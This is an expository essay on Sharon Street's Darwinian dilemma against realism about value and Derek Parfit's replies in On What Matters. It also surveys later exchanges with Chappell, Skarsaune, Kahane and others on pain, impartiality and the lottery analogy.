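# Parfit's Reply to Street's Darwinian Dilemma

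## Street's 2006 argument against realism about value

The Darwinian dilemma is an argument in metaethics, the study of what value judgements are about and whether any of them are true. Sharon Street published it in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) as an argument against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad, right or wrong, whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. Street argues that natural selection strongly influenced what humans value, and that realists cannot explain how creatures with this history came to know the truths about value that realists believe in. Derek Parfit, a realist, replied to her in 2011 and 2017.

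Street is a professor at New York University and works on how to fit ethics into a scientific picture of the world. Parfit (1942–2017) spent almost his whole career at All Souls College, Oxford, and was one of the most respected moral philosophers of his time. His first book, *Reasons and Persons* (1984), had almost no metaethics in it. According to Dancy's memoir for the British Academy, *Derek Parfit* (2020), he came to the subject later because he had always been haunted by the thought that if moral judgements do not state truths, then people care about things but nothing really matters. He tried to show otherwise in the three volumes of *On What Matters*.

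### What realists and constructivists disagree about

A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing, wanting or believing something. For example, the fact that a stove is hot is a reason not to touch it. Realism about value ("realism" for short) is the view that some truths about value or reasons hold independently of everyone's evaluative attitudes. Street's term "evaluative attitudes" covers desires, approval and disapproval, considered judgements, and even the unreflective feeling that something calls for a response, which an animal might have.

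Her example of independence is the claim that Hitler was morally depraved. Its truth depends in one way on Hitler's own attitudes, since it would have been false if he had valued peace and universal human rights. But realists think that, given what he did value, he was depraved no matter what anyone, including Hitler, thinks about it, even after long reflection.

Street's own view is constructivism, which holds that a person's reasons depend on what follows from that person's own values. In the version she sketches in 2006, someone has a reason to do something if the judgement that they have this reason would survive in reflective equilibrium, the state people reach by adjusting their particular judgements and general principles to one another until they cohere. Constructivists can therefore say that people are sometimes wrong about their reasons, since what someone believes today may not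 survive this adjustment. But they deny that anything has value independently of the whole set of a person's attitudes.

Realists disagree about what kind of truth this is. Naturalists identify facts about value with natural facts, much as water is identified with H2O, and think these facts have effects. Non-naturalists, including Parfit, hold that normative truths are not the kind of facts science studies and have no effects. Street mainly targets non-naturalism. She thinks naturalists face the same problem if they say that the good would be the same natural thing whatever anyone valued, because they have to start from their existing value judgements to find out which natural thing it is.

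### How selection shaped human values

Street adapts a caveat from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, saying that her argument shows what follows for philosophy if the evolutionary facts are roughly as she supposes. She calls her evolutionary claims speculations and doubts their details. She also warns against treating every trait as an adaptation. She considers only the outline of her evolutionary account secure enough to build on.

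As evidence, Street first compares judgements that people make in most cultures and periods with their reverses. People generally treat the fact that an act would help a family member as a reason to do it, rather than a reason not to. They think that good treatment calls for good treatment in return, rather than harm. They admire altruists, rather than thinking that altruists deserve dislike and punishment. The reversed judgements are logically possible, but creatures who lived by them would have left few descendants. Biologists explain the judgement about family by kin selection (relatives share genes, so a tendency to help them can spread) and the judgement about returning good treatment by reciprocal altruism (helping benefits the helper when the recipient is likely to return the help).

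A realist who thinks that people simply saw the truth of these judgements would expect the same pattern, so the lists alone prove less than they seem to. Street's other evidence is that chimpanzees also protect their young and help those who have groomed them or shared food with them. This is harder to explain in the realist's way, because chimpanzees presumably did not come to behave like this through moral reflection.

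Street claims that natural selection acted on what she calls basic evaluative tendencies, which are more primitive than beliefs such as that one ought to return favours, and that we don't inherit the beliefs themselves. These tendencies are unreflective, wordless urges to experience one thing as calling for another, such as the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its chicks. Language and reflection developed much later, and people can now notice such a tendency in themselves and resist it. Still, if the tendencies had been very different, our considered judgements would have differed too, in loosely matching ways. Had we evolved more like lions, males would often feel that they had reason to kill another male's offspring, and the mother would not resent the killer and would soon be receptive to him. Had we evolved like the social insects, each of us might care overwhelmingly for the community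 and hardly at all for our own survival.

These two cases raise a different worry from the one Street develops. Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, points out that selection for usefulness is only one kind of evolutionary explanation. Whales have horizontal tails because they descend from land mammals that ran by flexing their spines up and down, and a vertical tail would have served them just as well. Mogensen thinks that moral beliefs are in danger if they reflect similar accidents of ancestry. He argues that debunking arguments fail when they rest only on the point that selection did not favour true moral beliefs, which is the point Street's dilemma depends on.

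### If selection had nothing to do with the truth

Realists believe in truths about value that are independent of us, and they can hardly deny that natural selection influenced our judgements about value. Street asks whether that influence is related to those truths. The two possible answers, yes and no, are the horns of her dilemma.

Suppose a realist says that natural selection's influence on our value judgements is unrelated to the independent truths about value. Street compares relying on those judgements to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tide determine the boat's course. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by luck, because the wind and tide have nothing to do with where the sailor wants to go. Selection pushed our ancestors towards whatever judgements helped them reproduce. Since the number of logically possible value judgements is enormous, it would be an astonishing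 coincidence if the useful ones were also the true ones. Our judgements would therefore probably be mostly false. Street finds this conclusion far-fetched and counts it against realism.

Street's conclusion that our beliefs about value are "probably mostly false" is also stronger than it needed to be. Mogensen explains that epistemologists distinguish evidence that a belief is false from evidence that its source is untrustworthy. Learning that someone doctored the data behind a hypothesis removes the support for it without showing that it is wrong. The boat analogy seems to give us this second kind of evidence. To reach her stronger conclusion, Street has to assume that there are vastly many possible truths about value and that none is more likely than another. A realist who may assume even just that agony is bad will reject this, and much of the later argument is about whether realists may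 assume such things.

A realist might reply that people have reflected on their values for thousands of years and rejected many of them, so perhaps reflection has corrected the distortion caused by natural selection. Street agrees that reflection has had a large influence, but she argues that we can only test a value judgement against other value judgements, together with the non-evaluative facts. If selection contaminated all our value judgements, it also contaminated the ones we test with. Making our judgements consistent would not solve this, because a set of false judgements can be as consistent as a set of true ones.

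Street argues that this objection doesn't extend to science. Scientists also test beliefs by other beliefs, but their starting beliefs need not be mostly wrong. Our ancestors did better by having true beliefs about fires, cliffs and predators, and we can't explain why they did better without mentioning real fires and real predators. The contamination argument therefore works only if nothing similar holds for value, which is the subject of the other horn of the dilemma. The argument also assumes that a value judgement can draw support only from other judgements. Parfit answered in 2011 that some value judgements have a credibility of their own.

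### If selection favoured true judgements

Street thinks realists do better to say that there is a relation. On the tracking account, our ancestors' value judgements helped them reproduce because the judgements were true. As an example, she cites Parfit's suggestion, made to her in correspondence, that just as selection favoured cheetahs for their speed and giraffes for their long necks, it might have favoured human beings for "our ability to respond to reasons and to rational requirements".

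Street points out that the tracking account, on which natural selection favoured ancestors who could grasp evaluative truths, is a scientific hypothesis and must compete with other explanations of the same facts. She proposes instead the adaptive link account, on which value judgements spread because they led our ancestors to respond to their circumstances in ways that aided reproduction, whether or not the judgements were true.

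Suppose one of our ancestors comes home from a hunt with nothing, and a neighbour gives her meat. She has to register who fed her, which is an ordinary matter of fact, and on both accounts it was an advantage to get such facts right. She also has to take the gift as a reason to feed the neighbour some other day. The accounts differ on why people who took it that way left more descendants. On the tracking account, the gift really was a reason, and it was an advantage to be able to see reasons. On the adaptive link account, people who took it that way fed their neighbours, and the neighbours fed them again the next time they went hungry. The judgement linked a circumstance to a response, much as a reflex makes us pull a hand back from a hot surface, and it would have brought in just as much meat if it had been false.

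Street prefers the adaptive link account on three grounds. One is that it is more parsimonious. It explains why people shared meat in terms of hungry people, favours and the behaviour that followed, while the tracking account also needs independent truths about value.

Street's adaptive link account is also clearer than the realist's tracking account, because true beliefs are not always useful. An animal that could detect electromagnetic waves of the lowest frequencies would usually gain nothing from it and would have to spend energy on the organs it needed. Noticing a predator helps an animal because the predator might eat it. A non-natural truth about reasons cannot physically harm anyone, so a realist has to explain how perceiving one helped our ancestors. This is especially difficult for Parfit, who holds that such truths have no effects and so could not have helped anyone survive.

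Finally, the adaptive link account better explains the judgements people actually make. People have a deep tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. Many of us now think this is unjustified, so a realist cannot explain the tendency by saying that the judgements behind it are true. The adaptive link account can explain it, because favouring relatives and people likely to return favours would have helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. The account also explains why hardly anyone judges that plants matter more than people, or that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it. Such judgements would have been useless or harmful to our ancestors. A realist can say that they are false, but that does not explain why we lack them.

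As biology, Street's objection to the tracking account seems decisive, at least until someone says what advantage a judgement's truth gave beyond the behaviour the judgement produced. Knut Olav Skarsaune, who defends realism in *Darwin and moral realism* (2011), grants that Street is probably right to reject the tracking account, but disputes her further claim that a realist who asserts a relation has no other account to give.

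Street considers the possibility that we may grasp truths about value as we do astrophysics, through an ability that selection did not favour but that arose as a by-product of other useful abilities. She answers that an ability to grasp truths about value would have to be specialised and complex, and that it is no more likely to have arisen by accident than the human eye. If it instead developed from a more basic ability to grasp such truths, the origin of that ability would also need explaining. But a general capacity for reasoning is useful, and it is neither an accident nor a specialised ability to perceive value. Street does not show that it could not reach truths about value. Mogensen lists Parfit among the philosophers who think that we have some access to ethical truth apart from our evolved biases, and Street among those who doubt it.

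### How constructivism avoids the dilemma

Constructivists also say that selection is related to truths about value, but they think the truths depend on the values selection helped give us. Selection, culture and other influences gave each of us a starting stock of values, and what is valuable for us depends on which of these survive when we examine them in light of one another. For example, breaking our bones is bad because we evolved to mind it and this attitude survives scrutiny in light of our other values. It is therefore no coincidence that we believe it is bad, and our ancestors didn't need to perceive independent truths about value for us to be right. Constructivists can still criticise inherited values. If a man's contempt for outsiders would not survive scrutiny in light of his other values, he is mistaken about how he has reason to treat outsiders.

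Street denies that her own argument for constructivism also relies on contaminated judgements, because an alien with quite different values could follow her reasoning and reach the same conclusion. She assumes that the alien would share our standards for what counts as a reason to believe something. She thinks a version of the dilemma also applies to realism about those standards, but she does not argue for this in the paper. A more familiar objection to constructivism is that it implies someone with cruel but perfectly consistent values would have every reason to act on them. This objection became a main theme of the later exchange.

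### Pain

The badness of pain is perhaps the best case for realism. We can easily explain why we evolved to feel pain when something damages our bodies, and pain seems bad just because of what it is like. If so, selection gave us experiences that are bad in themselves, and we can hardly fail to notice that they are. Street considers the version of the claim that pain is bad that is hardest for her to deny, which is that a person's own pain gives that person a reason to stop it. She then asks what realists mean by "pain".

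Realists might use "pain" to mean a sensation that one could in principle enjoy. A patient with a broken leg might then like the sensation it gives him, thanks to a miracle drug. He would still have good reasons to let the leg heal, since he needs to walk, but it would be odd to insist that the sensation is one of them. And if disliking such sensations is no part of what pain is, there is an evolutionary explanation of why nearly everyone dislikes them, so realists face the original dilemma again.

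Realists might instead define pain as a sensation that the creature having it unreflectively takes as a reason to make it stop. This definition is more plausible, but it makes the badness of pain depend on an evaluative attitude, so its badness is not a realist truth by Street's definition. Street agrees that pain is bad, but she claims that an attitude helps to make it so.

Skarsaune objects that Street conflates several states of mind: disliking a sensation, feeling an urge to be rid of it, believing that one has a reason to stop it, and believing that it is bad. Pain may well require the dislike, but it cannot require the beliefs, or animals without concepts would feel no pain. Realists say that value is independent of our judgements about it, so that someone in agony who judges that his agony is not bad is making a mistake. They never said that value is independent of what people like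 and dislike. Parfit, in a manuscript he wrote after Street's paper appeared, explained pain as a sensation that the person having it dislikes. Street is free to define realism as she likes, but on the definition she needs here, Parfit, one of her intended opponents, would not be a realist about pain. On this point Skarsaune seems to be right.

### Skarsaune's argument by cases

Skarsaune considers the claim that pleasure is usually good, and pain usually bad, for the person who feels it. He asks what follows if the claim is true and if it is false, without choosing between the horns of Street's dilemma.

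Selection led our ancestors to value food, sex, company and their children's welfare largely by making these things pleasant, and to avoid injury by making it painful. People then judged the pleasant things good and the painful ones bad. If pleasure is good, those judgements are mostly correct, because selection made certain things good by making them pleasant, which also led people to believe they were good. Unlike the tracking account, this explanation doesn't claim that our ancestors survived by perceiving truths about value. Skarsaune calls it a pre-established harmony, a phrase he takes from the philosopher David Enoch, who gives a similar answer that starts from the goodness of survival.

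If the claim is false, we have no reason to take an aspirin for a headache or to prefer dental surgery with an anaesthetic, and a great many of our other value judgements are also wrong. Realists would then have to admit that we are badly mistaken. He writes, "It is not an objection to a map that it fits the terrain", meaning that this admission would not count against realism, because it would be true.

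The harmony covers only part of what people value. It can explain how a parent comes to be right that her child's welfare is worth pursuing, because she delights in it. But it does not explain how anyone could know that she owes more to her own child than to a stranger's, which is one of the judgements on Street's list. Skarsaune replies that evolved tendencies unconnected with pleasure and pain have a weaker hold on us. He says that Christian ethics rejects returning ill for ill, some followers of Nietzsche reject the admiration of altruists, and most people he knows reject contempt for outsiders. He does not claim to have settled how strong these influences are, and says the answer depends partly on empirical work.

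The remaining question is which case we are in. Street had already observed that evolved creatures would come to think pain is bad whether or not it was, and she thinks this makes the belief suspect for a realist. Skarsaune thinks that anyone who doubts that pain is bad has already given up most of what we believe about value, and that the evolutionary story adds nothing to the doubt.

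## Parfit's reply in On What Matters, 2011

Parfit thinks people can know some truths about reasons simply by thinking, as they can know that 7 + 5 = 12. His standard example is agony. Everyone has a reason to want to avoid being burnt or whipped because of what it is like, even someone who does not care about being burnt next week. He holds that such truths are necessary, meaning they could not have been otherwise, and that they cause nothing. They therefore cannot have caused anyone to believe them, so Parfit needed another explanation of how we know them. He gave one in the second volume of *On What Matters*, along with a reply to Street.

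### How we could know truths that cause nothing

When we see a tree, the tree helps cause our belief that it is there, which is a large part of why we trust our eyes. Parfit needs a different account for reasons, which don't cause our beliefs about them. He thinks that some beliefs have intrinsic credibility, meaning that their content alone makes them worth accepting. Richard Yetter Chappell's *Knowing What Matters* (2012) cites a passage in which Parfit acknowledges that this credibility causes nothing either. Responding to it therefore can't mean being affected by it. On Chappell's reading, we respond to a belief's credibility by having minds that dispose us to believe the right things.

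Parfit compares our knowledge of reasons to our knowledge of mathematics. Kantymir (2016), in *Varieties of Objectivity*, cites his remark that novelists invent their characters while mathematicians discover proofs, and explains that he thinks we discover truths about reasons too. Numbers have no effect on us, yet we get sums right. This is less puzzling if we consider a pocket calculator, which gives correct answers because of how its makers built it, even though numbers have no effect on its circuits. Parfit accepts that we may need to have felt pain to have the concept of agony, just as a child may need to see groups of objects before understanding that 1 + 2 = 3. But once we have the concepts, he thinks, we can know these truths by thought alone.

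But the calculator's designers knew arithmetic, whereas nobody who knew the truths about reasons designed us. Natural selection could have made us good at counting, because mistakes were harmful. A mother who saw five children leave the camp and four come back, and concluded that nobody was missing, might lose a child. We can hardly explain her loss without relying on the fact that five minus four is one. Street argues that nothing similar holds for reasons, since the judgement that a neighbour's gift calls for a return would have been just as useful if it were false. The comparison with mathematics helps Parfit show that we can know truths that have no effects, but it leaves open how we came to be able to judge reasons correctly.

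Parfit is not troubled by the thought that our minds might have been different. He thinks we can claim to have an ability even if we might have lacked it. Actual disagreement worries him more. If many people would still reject what seems self-evident to us after reasoning as well as anyone could, we would have to believe that we can recognise these truths and they can't. In a passage that Chappell quotes, Parfit asks, "How could we be so special?" He concludes that he has to defend the claim that people would not disagree so deeply in ideal conditions. His account of moral knowledge therefore depends partly on a prediction about what people would come to believe.

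### The Naturalist Argument for Normative Skepticism

This is Parfit's name for the kind of argument Street makes. Reconstructed from Chappell's account of the exchange, it has six premises:

1. People could hold any of a great many consistent sets of normative beliefs. Someone might think, for example, that pain matters on every day except Tuesday. Parfit accepts this.
2. If realism is true, at most one of these sets is entirely correct. Parfit accepts this.
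3. Normative truths cause nothing. Parfit accepts this.
4. Natural selection produced most of our normative beliefs. Parfit rejects this.
5. Natural selection would have produced the same beliefs whether or not they were true. Parfit accepts this.
6. We can justifiably hold our normative beliefs only if we can show, without assuming that any of them are true, that their causes were likely to lead us to the truth. Parfit rejects this.

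The conclusion is that if realism is true, we have no normative knowledge. Parfit's replies are mostly about the fourth and sixth premises.

### The clock

Parfit argues against the sixth premise by imagining a despot who orders people to show that a clock is right without assuming anything about what time it is. Nobody could do this, but that would be no evidence that the clock was wrong. Similarly, nobody could show that natural selection led us to some true beliefs about reasons without assuming something about which beliefs are true, and Parfit thinks this doesn't count against those beliefs.

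In *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, Katzke compares the clock with an argument by the philosopher Katia Vavova, who asks which rule Street is relying on. The rule might be that we should give up a belief when we have no good reason, independent of that belief, to think it true. But we would then also have to stop trusting our senses, because we can't check them without using them. Or the rule might be that we should give up a belief when we have good reason to think it mistaken. This is much more sensible, but Street would then need a reason to think that the beliefs that helped our ancestors reproduce differ from the true ones. We can't say that what is good differs from what spreads our genes unless we already have views about what is good.

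Katzke replies on Street's behalf that Street doesn't have to claim that useful beliefs and true beliefs sometimes differ. Nearly all realists already believe this, and Street only needs that belief to undermine their position. But a realist who thinks that useful and true beliefs sometimes differ needn't think that they usually do. She might think that selection led us to the truth about pain but led us astray about outsiders. Katzke's reply works only if the realist isn't entitled to this view about where the mistakes are, and the two sides disagree about whether she is.

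The clock analogy seems to answer anyone who demands a proof that assumes nothing. It is less effective against Street, who thinks we have learned something damaging about where our beliefs came from. If we found out that someone had set the clock by spinning its hands with his eyes shut, we should stop relying on it, even though we still wouldn't know the time. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, draws the same distinction between showing that a belief has an unreliable source and demanding a non-circular proof that its source is reliable.

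Parfit seems to see this too. On the page after the clock passage, he concedes that if evolutionary forces had produced most of our normative beliefs, this would "count strongly against the view that we can respond to" their intrinsic credibility (quoted by Chappell, who thinks Parfit should not have conceded this). Parfit had not changed his mind by 2017, when, as quoted in Chappell's *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018), he held that some causal origins would cast grave doubt on our beliefs. So Parfit accepts that rational intuition, the ability to recognise self-evident truths by thinking about them, could be debunked, but he thinks the evolutionary facts needed to debunk it are not as Street supposes. Much of his defence therefore rests on rejecting the fourth premise.

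### Reasons for belief

In the third volume, Parfit also argues that Street's argument undermines itself. Anyone who gives up realism because of her evidence about evolution relies on beliefs about what counts as a reason to believe something. Evolution shaped the faculties behind those beliefs too. If this discredits beliefs about reasons, we can't trust our belief that Street has given us a reason to accept her conclusion. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, adds that our belief in the premises of a debunking argument must ultimately rest on some principle that we find self-evident.

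Street had already answered a version of this charge in *Evolution and the Normativity of Epistemic Reasons* (2009), where she extends constructivism to reasons for belief, so that what people have reason to believe also depends on their attitudes. Berker (2011), in *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma*, explains that Street separates two things we might mean when we call one fact a reason to believe another. If we say that the moon's lack of water is a reason to believe there is no intelligent life there, we might mean that the lack of water makes such life less likely, or that, because it does, we have a reason to believe there is none.

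Street thinks the truth of the claim about reasons depends on our attitudes because of what belief is. On her account, part of believing something is treating whatever you think bears on its truth as a reason for or against believing it. She imagines a man called Ben who agrees that the lack of water makes life on the moon unlikely, but thinks that only considerations about what is amusing are reasons for belief. Ben announces that there is intelligent life on the moon. Street thinks he doesn't really believe it, because someone who ignores evidence in this way isn't forming beliefs about the matter. If she is right, nobody who has beliefs could be badly wrong about whether evidence gives reasons for them, and we don't need independent truths about reasons to explain why we get this right.

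Realists could reject this account of belief, or they could say that facts about what makes something likely are themselves normative. Street argues that they face the Darwinian dilemma again either way. She can appeal to evidence without contradicting her own view. On her view, we have reasons to follow evidence because we are engaged in forming beliefs. She suggests that we have to form beliefs to act at all, or that our practical values give us reason to form them.

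Berker thinks that Ben's case doesn't show what Street needs. Ben might be hopeless at reasoning about the moon and still weigh evidence in the ordinary way when he turns to philosophy. He might then form a genuine but false belief about reasons, namely that the lack of water is no reason to believe anything about the moon. Street also discusses only inductive reasons, which make a conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. Berker says that Street's opponents have a stronger case with deductive reasons and with beliefs that we don't infer from anything else, including the self-evident beliefs that matter most to Parfit.

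Berker's objection to the Ben case seems right, but it doesn't show that Street's argument undermines itself. She can borrow the standards of evidence that realists accept and argue that realism fails by those standards. If the standards are doubtful on a realist view, that is one more problem for realists. She wants us to conclude that reasons depend on us, not that we know nothing about them. Parfit's charge does make her view harder to accept. Anyone who fully accepts her view has to agree that our reasons to believe that the earth is round depend on our attitudes, and many philosophers who might say this about ethics would not say it about evidence.

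The two cases also differ. Natural selection favoured treating smoke as a sign of fire because smoke does make fire likely, but Street thinks that selection had no such connection with truths about what to do. A realist who claims that beliefs about practical reasons are as secure as beliefs about evidence has to explain this difference away.

### Whether selection explains impartial beliefs

Debunking arguments usually start from what *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* calls the causal premise, the claim that natural selection explains the belief in question. Parfit argues over several pages of the second volume that our normative beliefs don't fit this premise well. In the third volume, he gives the example of the belief that everyone's well-being matters equally. Someone who acted on this belief would feed a stranger's child as readily as his own, and would probably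 leave fewer descendants than his neighbours.

Parfit thinks that if a belief spread because communities that accepted it were more likely to survive and flourish, this does not in itself cast doubt on the belief. His argument is therefore mainly about selection among individuals, where the belief in equal well-being also looks most disadvantageous.

The best-known defence of a similar claim is De Lazari-Radek and Singer's *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2012). They start from a problem that troubled the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Pursuing one's own good and pursuing everyone's good seemed to him equally rational, and he could not find a way to decide between them when they conflict. De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that natural selection explains the appeal of egoism but not the appeal of universal benevolence, the principle that one individual's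 good matters no more than another's, and they conclude that we should trust benevolence.

They also explain how evolved creatures could have come to grasp such a principle. They suggest that reason "comes as a package that could not be economically divided" (quoted in Hauskeller, *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics*, 2015). Our ancestors needed to reason to survive. The same ability lets people do advanced physics, which did not help our ancestors survive, and it might also let people see moral truths. This is a good answer to Street's comparison with the eye.

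Hauskeller objects that the package already explains why people hold impartial beliefs, as a by-product of a useful ability, so we don't need to add that these beliefs are true. The comparison with physics doesn't remove this worry, because physicists can test their ideas and reject most of them, whereas no experiment would show whether a stranger's child matters as much as one's own. The package shows that an ability to grasp moral truths could have evolved without being useful in itself, but it doesn't give us much reason to think we have this ability.

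It is also doubtful that selection explains egoism. Kahane points out that people who cared only about themselves would have done badly in the small, close communities where our ancestors lived. Crisp agrees that selection would favour neither pure egoism nor pure impartiality, since we should expect concern for relatives along with some bias towards oneself. If we treated the lack of an evolutionary explanation as a mark of truth, we would have as much reason to trust egoism as benevolence, and these can't both be correct. So Parfit needs some positive sign that reason led us to our impartial beliefs. Kahane also warns against "comforting just not so stories", which are confident claims that evolution can't explain some belief, often made by people who want to keep it.

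Selection might also have produced impartial beliefs indirectly. It gave us a strong aversion to our own suffering and concern for the suffering of some people close to us. It may also have favoured a habit of treating like cases alike, because people who reasoned consistently understood their surroundings better. Someone with both tendencies might notice that a stranger's pain is just like his own, find no difference that could matter, and conclude that it gives him the same kind of reason. This belief might harm his reproductive prospects even though the tendencies that led to it improved them. Cofnas (2020) devotes a chapter of his doctoral thesis to a "how-possibly" debunking explanation of universal benevolence, which describes how the belief could have arisen without claiming that it arose that way.

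But consistency alone does not lead to impartiality. An egoist can consistently say that each person should pursue his own good, and someone who thinks that nothing matters is consistent too. The explanation has to start from the evolved concern for suffering and assume that people regard the difference between themselves and others as unimportant. Parfit could say that we use reason to see that this difference is unimportant. He could add that if selection made us care about consistency, it made us better at finding the truth. Street would answer that consistency helps only if we start from beliefs that are roughly right. Still, we now have a possible explanation of the belief in Parfit's own example that doesn't appeal to its truth, and he would have to show that an explanation in terms of reason is better.

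### Impartiality without suffering

Kahane has a further objection that applies to Parfit even if selection can't explain impartiality. Universal benevolence requires us to count everyone's good equally, but it doesn't specify what is good for anyone. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that their principle has no content without a theory of well-being. The natural theory is that suffering is bad and happiness is good, but these are among the easiest beliefs for evolutionists to explain. If an evolutionary explanation discredits a belief, we would have to give up both beliefs. We might be left with the views that are hardest to explain in this way, such as that the best life consists of ascetic contemplation of deep truths, and an impartial concern for everyone's contemplation would be a very strange form of utilitarianism.

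Parfit's standard example of a self-evident truth is about agony, so this is a serious problem for him. He might reply that selection explains less here than it seems to. Our ancestors would have pulled their hands out of the fire because they hated the sensation, and also believing they had a reason to do so would have added little. This is reasonable, but on Street's account the wordless urge came first, and people formed beliefs to match it once they could reflect. If hating pain leads reflective creatures to believe that they have reason to avoid it, selection still explains most of the belief.

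According to Kahane, Parfit appears to give another answer to the dilemma in the second volume. Evolution may have led us to believe that pain is bad, but we also find the belief plausible on its own merits when we think about it. This is compatible with Parfit's concession, which concerns what would follow if evolution had produced most of our normative beliefs. If evolution does not explain enough of them, we have some evidence that we can respond to intrinsic credibility, and we could then rely on that ability when we judge that agony gives us a reason to avoid it.

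People who favour their own families can defend their beliefs in the same way. This is a serious difficulty for de Lazari-Radek and Singer, who want to use evolution to discredit partiality but not impartiality. Parfit can accept it more easily, because his reply to Street doesn't depend on discrediting partiality in this way. But he does need many normative beliefs that natural selection doesn't explain, even indirectly, and the belief that everyone's well-being matters equally is less clearly one of them than he supposes.

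## The replies to Parfit and his 2017 response

Parfit compared Street to a despot who orders people to show that a clock is right without assuming anything about the time, but Street doesn't ask for that. In *Objectivity and Truth: You'd Better Rethink It* (2016), which she had circulated in draft for several years, she agrees that a realist may give an answer that ultimately begs the question. She addressed more of Parfit's objections in *Nothing 'Really' Matters, but That's Not What Matters* (2017), her chapter in Peter Singer's edited volume of essays on Parfit. Chappell argued in the same volume that Parfit had conceded too much to her. Parfit responded to both in the third volume of *On What Matters*.

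### The normative lottery

Street's 2016 paper is mainly a reply to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who, like Parfit, believed in moral truths that have no effects. Street finds it puzzling that natural causes should have given us values that match such truths. *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a blog post about her draft, describes three responses. We can say that value depends on our attitudes, as Street does, and then there is no match to explain. We can look for a causal explanation, like the one we have for our ability to notice predators, but truths without effects can't be part of a causal explanation. Or we can say, as Dworkin did, that our values happen to match the truth.

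A realist might reply that helping others is good and that selection favoured creatures who wanted to help others, so selection led us towards the truth. In a passage that Chappell quotes, Street objects that this kind of answer gives us no reason to think our values track the truth and "merely confidently reasserts" that they do. According to Sepielli's review of *Does Anything Really Matter?*, the volume Singer edited, Street makes the same complaint in 2017, that the realist uses the content of a judgement to vindicate the process that produced it. Philosophers in a species that had evolved to love cruelty could likewise argue that cruelty is good and that selection, by making them love it, had led them towards the truth.

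Street compares the realist to someone who insists that she has won the New York Lottery when all she knows is that she entered it. There are countless consistent sets of values, and if realism is true, at most a few of them are correct. Natural causes might have given us any of the others. Street concludes that if there are independent truths about value, our values are probably mistaken.

Street calls the other losers ideally coherent eccentrics, imagined agents whose values are bizarre or cruel but fully consistent. Examples are a Caligula who delights in torture, and people who live only to count blades of grass or clasp their hands. Some antirealists, following Kant, think no fully consistent agent could be like Caligula. Street follows Hume and thinks one could, though she doubts this matters much to anyone's actual moral decisions.

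### Future Tuesday Indifference

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit described a man who cares about his future pains in the usual way, except that he never cares about pains on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this was plainly irrational, because pain is no easier to bear on a Tuesday. Street replied in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that if the man's values really are consistent, he is not making a mistake.

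Street distinguishes two ways of imagining him. His indifference might end at midnight as Tuesday begins, so that he bitterly regrets having booked an operation without an anaesthetic. Street points out that his earlier and later selves are then effectively in conflict. If he seems irrational to us, this may be because he keeps sabotaging himself. Alternatively, he might not care about the pain on Tuesday either. But if he doesn't mind the sensation while he is having it, it is hard to see why we should call it agony, since Parfit agrees that pain is a sensation people dislike.

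Chappell proposed another reading in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). A realist can make the case harder for Street by supposing that the man hates the pain on Tuesday as much as anyone would, but believes every day, including Tuesday, that Tuesday's pain gives him no reason to avoid it. He really is in agony, and his attitudes don't conflict over time. Most people would still think he is missing something, but Street has to say that he is only very unlike us.

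### Where the odds come from

Chappell's main objection to the lottery analogy is that no chance mechanism picked the truth about pain. We know that a lottery ticket is very unlikely to win because we know that such a mechanism picks the winner and gives every ticket the same chance. Chappell thinks it far more likely that pain is bad than good, and he finds nothing in Street's argument that should change his mind. If Street says that he ought to give every set of values equal odds, whatever his own standards imply, she is relying on the kind of independent normative truth that she rejects.

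A simple calculation illustrates the dispute. Suppose a woman is 90 per cent confident that pain is bad. She then learns that evolution had an 80 per cent chance of giving humans this belief if it is true, and the same chance if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, her new confidence is:

(0.9 × 0.8) ÷ (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.72 ÷ 0.80 = 0.9

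Her confidence stays the same, and it would do so for any nonzero chance that was equal in both cases. Someone who began with the lottery player's one in a million would also end there. So in this calculation the evolutionary facts don't lower anyone's confidence, and the dispute is over whether the realist is entitled to start at 0.9.

Street can ask why the woman was 90 per cent confident that pain is bad. Perhaps she began at 50 per cent and moved to 90 because the claim seemed obvious, and she thought it was nine times likelier to seem obvious if it was true than if it was false. If she learns that it would have seemed just as obvious either way, she has to go back to 50 per cent. Chappell and Parfit would deny that she was treating a feeling of obviousness as evidence. They think she may start with high confidence because the claim is credible in itself. Chappell is right that the lottery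 analogy doesn't show otherwise, since it assumes equal odds, but he hasn't shown that the realist may start at 90 per cent.

Hopster argues that Street's puzzle about why our values would match the truth depends on which judgements we count as ones we could have held, and that it threatens particular realist views but not realism in general. If we include every logically possible set of values, it looks like a miracle that we got anything right. It looks much less surprising if we include only the values that intelligent social animals who raise their young together might develop.

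Timothy Williamson gave a different kind of reply in 2025. Street had imagined communities that use the word "good" for different properties, and argued that no standard independent of everyone's attitudes makes one community's usage better. According to *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), Williamson asks why both communities couldn't be stating mind-independent truths. If they can, the lottery has many winning tickets. This may help naturalists, but it is less useful to Parfit. He believes that Caligula is wrong about what he has reason to do, so it wouldn't help Parfit if Caligula were saying something true about a different property.

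### Two ways to explain why we are reliable

Chappell thinks the deeper disagreement is over what counts as explaining our reliability. A substantive explanation assumes some particular truths in a domain and then shows how our minds would lead us to believe them. For example, if we found aliens who cared about each other's welfare, we would judge that they were roughly right about morality, and we might explain this by saying that they evolved in a place where cooperation was advantageous. We can explain our own reliability in the same way if we assume that caring about others is good.

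A constitutive explanation relies only on the general nature of its domain. For example, physical objects by their nature have effects, which explains how creatures with senses can detect them. Street can also explain value this way. On her view, truths about our reasons are by nature what follows from our own values, so we can expect to find them by reasoning from those values. Chappell says that Street accepts only constitutive explanations and that realists should reject this restriction, because when we decide what to believe, we may draw on everything we already believe, including that pain is bad.

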